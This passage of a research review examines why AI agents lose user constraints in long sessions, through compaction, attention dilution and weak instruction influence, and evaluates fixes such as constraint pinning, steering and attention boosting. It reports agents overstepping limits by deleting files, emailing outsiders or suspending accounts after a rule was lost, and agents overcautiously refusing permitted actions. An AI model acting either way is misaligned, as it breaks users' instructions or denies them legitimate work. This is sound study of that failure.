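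Xiang also found that attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's trace fades only around steps 512 to 1,000 of training. Before that, attention weights missed the information that travels by relay, and later the sinks dominated the weights. Li and colleagues' plot has a similar problem, because a falling share of attention does not necessarily mean that less information about the system prompt reaches the reply.

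### Which positions the architecture favours

A token's position also affects its influence, regardless of its content. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed two opposing effects in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. The first comes from the causal mask, which restricts heads to reading backward. It favours early tokens, because every later token can pass their content on. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the total influence shifts towards the first token as the number of layers grows.

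Position encodings, which tell the model where tokens are, often favour nearby tokens instead. In a simple kind, each attention weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−m) for every token of distance. After t + 1 layers, the total influence of a token x positions back is then roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

The first factor is a binomial coefficient that counts the routes between the two positions, and the second is the penalty for distance. The product is largest at about

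x = t / (e^m − 1)

With t = 32 and m = 0.01, the peak is about 3,200 tokens back. A deeper network moves the peak further back, and a stronger penalty brings it closer. Rotary encodings, which are more common in current models, have a similar but weaker effect.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which the proofs leave out. Wu and colleagues trained small networks with and without them on sequences of eight items and their labels. Deeper networks without residual connections favoured early items more strongly, as predicted, but adding the connections made the effect of depth inconsistent. Performance was rarely worst in the middle unless the training data favoured the first and last positions. Because the researchers varied both the architecture and the data, these results are causal, but only for tiny networks. They suggest that a large model's bias towards certain positions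 comes partly from its training text.

### Keeping similar items apart

As a session gets longer, it also tends to contain more material that competes with the rule. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) tested leading models on the colour Stroop task, which requires naming the colour a word is printed in, even when the word names a different colour. The instruction is short, but the model has to keep applying it and override the automatic response of reading the word. The models failed as the list of words grew longer. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026, and Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, describes a complete loss of the ability to override the automatic response.

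Patel and colleagues conclude that transformer attention lacks executive control, which in psychology means keeping to a goal despite distractions. But a wrong answer on the Stroop task doesn't show which part of the network failed, and attention heads share little with human attention except the name. Lack of storage is an unlikely cause. de Langis (2026) found that models score above typical human levels on most working-memory tests, but that this isn't associated with better results on tests of executive control. Xiong (2026) reports in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, so large models' limits on such tasks don't follow from the architecture alone.

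Studies that intervene on activations show in more detail how a model can confuse similar items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists of people and what they love, followed by a question about one of them. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a list of files and what the user has allowed for each. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from one prompt into another:

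| | List | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann – ale, Joe – jam, Pete – pie, Tim – tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Other prompt | Joe – ale, Ann – pie, Pete – jam, Tim – tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

The answer after the swap shows what the copied activations contained. The model should answer "jam" if they pointed to the second entry in the list, "ale" if they pointed to whatever goes with Ann, and "pie" if they pointed to the word "pie" itself. Pointing to the word itself is useful for questions like "Who loves tea?", where the name comes before the drink, so the activations at the name can't contain information about the drink.

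In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three. Earlier work on short lists had suggested that models rely on an entry's position. In lists of 20 entries, position worked well only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position alone accounted for about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of its other answers came from neighbouring entries. If the agent looked up permissions this way, it might apply the permission for one file to the next file on the list.

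The researchers then put unrelated sentences between the entries of a similar task. The mixture in Gemma-2-2B stayed much the same at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the pointer based on the matching name grew weaker. At 10,000 tokens, the information about position had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. This is the most direct evidence here that distance changes how a model retrieves information. It comes from interventions, but only on one small model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why models do worst with information in the middle of a long text.

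A list of permissions can also change during a session. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this kind of change using descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and a question about one box. Probes at the last token of CodeLlama-13B identified the contents of that box with nearly 90% accuracy, but they located objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The model apparently collects the relevant information when it reaches the question, rather than keeping an up-to-date inventory as it reads.

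That part of the evidence is correlational, but Tang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of individual attention heads to see which ones affected the answer. Some heads in the later layers attend from the last token to the right object and make the model more likely to name it. Researchers often use the term "retrieval heads" for heads that fetch a particular piece of earlier text. *Attention heads of large language models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews these along with many other types. The prompts about boxes are only a few sentences long, so they don't show how well such heads work at 20,000 tokens.

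The model handles removing an object differently from adding one. It tags the removed object, which makes it less likely to name that object in any context, not just as contents of the box it left. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new mistakes, confirmed that the models made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. If a model handles permissions the same way, it would have to work out whether deletion is allowed when it reaches the delete command, using every message that granted or withdrew permission, rather than keeping an up-to-date record. A withdrawal meant for one folder might also affect others.

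## What restores the link between constraint and action?

A fix can also reveal what went wrong. Suppose the coding agent deletes the old folder after 20,000 tokens, and the developers replay the session with one thing changed. If the agent asks before deleting when they put the user's rule back into its context, the text of the rule was missing. If the rule was there all along and the agent asks only when they increase the attention the rule gets, the rule's influence was too weak. But a successful fix can mislead, because it may just make the agent more cautious or supply information that the model never took from the user's sentence.

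### When the software removes the rule

According to Summer Yue, compaction removed the instruction that should have stopped OpenClaw from deleting her inbox. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how often this happens and what the agent does afterward. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. After some routine work, a language model summarized the session. The user then asked for something the rule prohibited, and a program inspected the agent's tool call. Chen tested nine rules on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

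With the full history in context, no model broke a rule in 189 trials. After a single compaction, models broke a rule in 30% of trials, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When the session had never contained a rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction undid roughly two thirds of the rule's effect.

Three language models then checked 81 of the summaries to see whether each still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it hadn't. One of the models marked the rule as missing from every summary, so the rule counted as surviving only if both of the others found it. Some of the 63 summaries may therefore have kept the rule, in which case the true violation rate after a deletion is probably above 40%.

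This correlation doesn't prove that the deletions caused the violations, because some rules may be both easier to omit and easier to break. Chen therefore edited the summaries that GLM-5.1 received. The model broke the rules 60% of the time when the summary omitted them and 0% of the time when Chen put them back into the same summary. It also never broke them in an uncompressed session of 5,900 tokens, so length wasn't the problem.

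Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using five rules that a model has no reason to follow unless someone states them. The table gives the violation rates, with 15 trials for each figure:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came mostly from its summaries, because as an agent it broke the rules about half the time when it read another model's summary. But after reading DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules much less often than DeepSeek did, so Chen goes too far in concluding that only the summariser matters.

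Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. Software that discards the oldest messages did worse than software that summarises them, while a method that always keeps the first message caused no violations.

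The kind of rule also mattered. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, 14 for a ban on deleting tables from a production database, and only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Deleting an old folder is more ordinary than deleting production tables, so the agent in the running example may be less likely to ask unprompted.

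### A summary that keeps the constraints

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summarising by itself does harm. Five models worked in simulated workplaces where the forbidden action became available only after some legitimate steps. In one task, the user asks the agent to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of a website's software. The agent must not carry out the plan, and if a preliminary check fails, it must wait for the person in charge. The check then fails, and a command that restores the old version becomes available.

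The researchers compared three versions of the context on four such tasks, with 100 runs of each version:

| What the agent could read | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| The full original context | 0% |
| A summary that kept the constraints | 0% |
| A summary that left out the constraints | 87% |

Condensing the session did no harm as long as the summary kept the constraints. The researchers deliberately left the constraints out of the summaries behind the 87% figure, and they chose the four tasks with the highest violation rates in an earlier experiment, so the figure does not estimate how often compaction causes accidents. Across all ten tasks in that earlier experiment, the violation rate was 62% without the constraints and 0% with the full context.

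The summaries without constraints also changed the task. The user had asked for a plan, but the summary gave the objective as getting the site working again and listed a direct way to do so as available. An agent that reads only this has little reason not to act. Its action violates the user's instructions, but the failure doesn't measure how well the model tracks a constraint it can read.

The success of the other summary is also ambiguous, because it both preserved the constraints and made them more prominent, listing them under a heading in capital letters shortly before the agent had to decide. The runs with the full context didn't test distance either. In the published example, the critical decision came on the third turn.

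Keeping the text isn't always enough. In another experiment with six other tasks, the agents could read the full constraints and still broke them in 28 of 300 runs in which a forbidden action was available. In one task, similar to the deletion rule, the user asked the agent to sort a mailbox but not to delete any message without confirmation. Ying and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 violations occurred in each task.

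Conversely, some agents behaved well without the constraint. The researchers removed a ban on suspending accounts from the summary of a moderation task, then gave that summary to two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash suspended five accounts, while hy4-preview asked for approval first. If hy4-preview had done the same with the ban in its context, an observer could easily have attributed its behavior to the ban.

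### Pinning the constraint

One remedy for deletion is to exempt constraints from compaction. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the software stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every summary. Pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It also worked when the software pinned the relevant rule along with 15 others.

An agent that refused every action would also have no violations, so Chen tested permitted versions of the same actions, such as sending email to a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. With pinned rules, the agents carried out 99% of the permitted actions. With the rule in its original place in an uncompressed session, they carried out 90% and wrongly refused the rest. So pinning didn't prevent violations by making the agents generally cautious.

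Pinning may have produced the better result by moving the rule closer to the action. That shorter distance would also explain why agents in the study by Shen and colleagues followed an approval rule more reliably when the user repeated it, even though the original was still in the context. To test only for deletion, a researcher should put the rule back where it was. To test for distance, the researcher should leave the original in place and add a copy near the action.

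Pinning requires a rule that the software can recognise and quote, but a user may imply a constraint over several messages instead. Pinning also doesn't preserve other information that the rule depends on. If the software pins "never delete a file without asking me" but the summary loses the user's later approval for one folder, the agent will ask again, which is safe but annoying. Losing a later message that withdraws an approval could be much worse, because the agent might then delete files without permission.

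### Adding an instruction to the activations

When the text is intact and the model still breaks the constraint, researchers can try to strengthen the constraint's effect inside the network. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, did this with four small models that are now old. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that were the same except that one contained an instruction, such as "answer using lowercase letters only". At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the residual stream at one layer and computed the average difference

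v = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

where xᵢ⁺ comes from the prompt with the instruction and xᵢ from the one without it. They scaled v to length 1, which gives a direction u. While the model processed a new prompt and wrote its answer, they replaced the residual stream x′ at that layer with

x′ + (z̄ − x′·u) u

where z̄ is the average position along u of prompts that contain the instruction. If those prompts average 12 and the current value is 5, for example, the method adds 7 units of u. It therefore moves every token's activations to where the instruction would typically have put them.

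Without any written instruction, the models satisfied a formatting constraint about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, adherence was already between 60% and 90%, and steering clearly improved it in two of the four models. When the researchers steered for brevity, Phi-3's outline of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23 as they increased the size of the vector.

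Steering slightly lowered answer quality, by about as much as writing the instruction into the prompt did. In a few cases, the steered models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. An average over many prompts also loses detail. For example, one kind of instruction required the answer to end with a particular sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt, and a single vector can't specify which sentence to write.

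The vector for "do not use the word X" made the model more likely to write X, apparently because the average difference mostly encoded the word itself rather than the ban. Stolfo and colleagues instead computed the vector for "include the word X" and subtracted it. This made the banned words rarer, but it doesn't show that models normally follow such a ban by subtracting anything.

A vector would be a poor substitute for the deletion rule, because the method adds it at every token whatever the agent is doing. At best, the agent would ask more often about everything. The same vector can also help on some inputs and have a weaker or opposite effect on others, according to earlier work cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 study of the method's side effects.

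### Amplifying the effect the instruction already has

A recent successor, *DIAL* (2026), starts from the effect of the written instruction on the model's output. It uses a known technique called classifier-free guidance, in which the model predicts the next token once with the instruction and once without it. Guidance then combines the two sets of probabilities:

p_α ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

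With α = 1, this is just the model's ordinary response to the instruction. A smaller α weakens the instruction's effect and a larger one exaggerates it. For the choice between asking and deleting, the formula becomes

log-odds at α = log-odds without the rule + α · (change due to the rule)

Suppose the log-odds of asking rather than deleting are −6 without the rule and −2 with it. The rule raises the log-odds by 4, but the agent would probably still delete the folder. With α = 2, the log-odds would be −6 + 2 · 4 = 2, and the agent would probably ask. If the rule didn't change the log-odds, they would stay at −6 for every α. Guidance can therefore help distinguish a constraint whose effect is too weak from one that has no effect on the output.

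Guidance requires two runs of the model for every token. *DIAL* avoids this by training a small additional network, an adapter, to imitate guidance at different strengths in a single run. At each token, the adapter uses the instruction and the current activations to compute a direction and a threshold. If the activations fall short of the threshold, the adapter moves them just far enough to reach it, and otherwise it leaves them alone. Unlike a fixed vector, the adapter can respond to what the model is writing at that point. One adapter works for instructions that were not in its training data, and the model keeps 96–99% of its speed. Combining the adapter with a written instruction also improved adherence to constraints that a program can verify, such as "Respond in JSON".

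The adapter that compares activations with a threshold is a network that researchers added, so this improvement doesn't show that the model has learned to check its output. Guidance also made the text less coherent when α was above 2.

### Giving the instruction more attention

Researchers can also leave the content of the activations alone and change where the attention heads read from. SpotLight, a method that Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduced, measures what share of each head's attention goes to the instructions. If the share ψ is below a target, which they usually set to 10%, the method adds

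ln(target / ψ)

to the logit of every instruction token. A share of 1% then rises to about 9%. In conversations of five turns, accuracy normally fell by an average of 18.2%, but with SpotLight it fell by only 9.3%. Simply repeating the instructions at every turn also helped a lot. In a separate comparison, it cut the fall from about 20% to about 5%.

Venkateswaran and Contractor left very long contexts to later work, and SpotLight would have to intervene much more strongly in them. With an even share of the attention, a 10-token rule in a 20,000-token session receives 0.05%. To reach the target, SpotLight would have to multiply the rule's weights by 200 in every head, including heads unrelated to the rule.

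Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, instead add the same constant to the instruction's logits in every head, however much attention the instruction already gets. They model instruction following as a competition between rules from the instruction and rules from the rest of the text. In that model, a constant B multiplies the weight of each instruction rule relative to a competing one by

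e^B

Contrary text then has to be correspondingly stronger to override the instruction. But the same factor also weakens everything else in the prompt, including facts the model needs to answer the question.

With Llama-3-8B, this method raised success from 69% to 88% on instructions to express an emotion and from 86% to 92.5% on instructions to adopt a persona. It made no difference on factual questions. Among the competing methods, strong activation steering produced repetitive, incoherent text, and SpotLight with a high target produced readable text that ignored the question. For example, when a user asked for a definition of art and the instruction was to sound sad, the output only described feeling sad.

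Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tried to avoid such effects with a method called DIRECTER. It amplifies the keys of the instruction tokens by a factor of 100 and then compares the resulting choice of next token with the model's original choice. It accepts the new token only if

original probability of the new token ≥ 0.5 · original probability of the old one

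and otherwise amplifies the keys in fewer layers, or in none. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems with a required answer format. PASTA is an older method that reduces attention to everything except the instructions in selected heads.

| Method | Followed the format | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
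| PASTA | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA and SpotLight improved the format but made the mathematics worse. DIRECTER improved both, but so did giving the model a few worked examples, which requires no access to the model's internals. On a benchmark of instructions in long contexts, DIRECTER raised the score from 40.9 to 51.7 on tasks that required using several documents, but by less than two points on the other two kinds of task. On the same benchmark, SpotLight gained about two points on one kind of task and lost about two on each of the others.

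Kang and Kim also amplified randomly chosen prompt tokens instead of the instructions. On a standard test of formatting rules, accuracy was 77.5% without intervention, 79.2% with random tokens amplified and 81.8% with the instructions amplified. So up to two fifths of the improvement may not come from increased attention to the instructions, although the result for random tokens varied by about a percentage point between runs.

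DIRECTER's safeguard also limits it to changing close decisions, so it can't correct the agent when a strong habit outweighs the constraint. In the example with log-odds of −2, asking is about 14% as likely as deleting, far below the required 50%, so the method would reject the change and the agent would delete the folder.

### Writing before acting

Written reasoning can put the constraint next to the action without changing the network. Before issuing a command, the agent might write "The user told me to ask before deleting files, and `rm -r old/` deletes a folder". Both pieces of information are then a few tokens from the command, and the sentence states that `rm` is a kind of deletion. But the agent writes this only if it has already retrieved the rule, so the difficult retrieval has to happen when it starts to reason.

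Reasoning can also fill the context with text other than the constraint. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told 14 models to reason step by step before answering prompts with constraints. On IFEval, a set of simple formatting and wording rules, 13 did worse than without reasoning. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. On ComplexBench, where constraints depend on one another, all 14 did worse.

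The loss was much smaller in the strongest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its built-in reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. All of these models are old by now. Reasoning can help, though, when a model has to notice a constraint unprompted. When Qwen3-235B reasoned first in TriggerBench, it gave many more of the reminders that were due.

The researchers read the answers and found that reasoning helped with formatting, such as producing valid JSON, and with precise rules about wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and neglected a word limit, or when it added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. One model inserted English text when told to reply only in a foreign language.

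To see whether reasoning draws attention away from the constraints, Li and colleagues measured

constraint attention = (1/|C|) Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

where C is the set of tokens that state the constraints and aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, averaged over the heads of a layer. They compared this value during the answer with and without reasoning. In most cases it was lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger where reasoning had made the answer worse.

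Some of this drop is automatic, because the reasoning adds tokens that take a share of the attention. The measure also counts only attention to the constraint's original wording. If the model restates the constraint in its reasoning and attends to that copy while answering, constraint attention falls even though the information is now closer to the answer.

Dilution alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because the length of the reasoning had no meaningful correlation with adherence. More plausibly, the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Reasoning about the constraint may help the model follow it, while reasoning about the topic gives the model other things to follow. Researchers could test this by replacing a sentence about the topic with one of equal length that restates the constraint.

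Li and colleagues also asked the models to review their reasoning and answer, and to revise the answer if necessary. On IFEval, this raised the scores of 11 of the 14 models compared with reasoning alone. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning. But the review made several of the smallest models perform worse, and on ComplexBench it lowered the scores of 10 models. A review therefore helps only if the model can judge its own answer correctly. Kruthof's proposals had the same weakness, since their accompanying checklists never flagged a departure from the brief.

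An agent also needs the review to happen before it acts. A model can rewrite an essay that turns out too long, but it can't always restore a folder it has deleted. The software would have to hold back the delete command until the agent had compared it with the rule.

### Missing text, weak influence or a failed comparison

The clearest diagnosis is a storage failure, in which the summary that the software gave the model left out the user's rule. When Chen put the deleted rule back, GLM-5.1 obeyed it again. Better attention could not have recovered the user's wording from that summary. A more cautious model might have asked anyway, but out of its own habits rather than because of the user's rule.

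The informative results on routing come from sessions in which the constraint was present throughout. If amplifying the constraint's existing effect makes the model comply, the constraint was already reaching the output, but too weakly. Increasing attention to the constraint, as split-softmax does, is a less specific test because it can help even if a lack of attention didn't cause the failure. When a steering vector works without any written instruction, the vector itself supplies the constraint, so the result shows only that the later layers can respond to that direction.

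A test of checking needs cases in which the constraint applies and cases in which it doesn't. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested this by telling models to refuse requests on certain topics and answer all others. Some harmless requests resembled forbidden ones. With the usual 10% target, SpotLight increased correct refusals and, on average, also slightly increased answers to harmless requests. With higher targets, the models refused more requests of both kinds. PASTA made two models refuse every harmless request. Extra attention can therefore help a model apply a rule to the right cases up to a point, but beyond that it only makes refusal more likely.

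*The Safety Operator* (2026) points out that these methods also can't reduce an instruction's effect below its normal level when the instruction has too much influence and causes a mistaken refusal.

Pinning did best on this kind of test, since the agents in Chen's experiment refused the forbidden actions and carried out nearly all the permitted ones. To send an email to a colleague but not to an outside lawyer, they had to consider both the rule and the address. This behaviour is what one would expect if the agents checked each action against the rule, although nobody traced the comparison inside the network. The corresponding test for the deletion rule would include a harmless rename, a folder the user has approved for deletion and a script that deletes files without any indication that it does.
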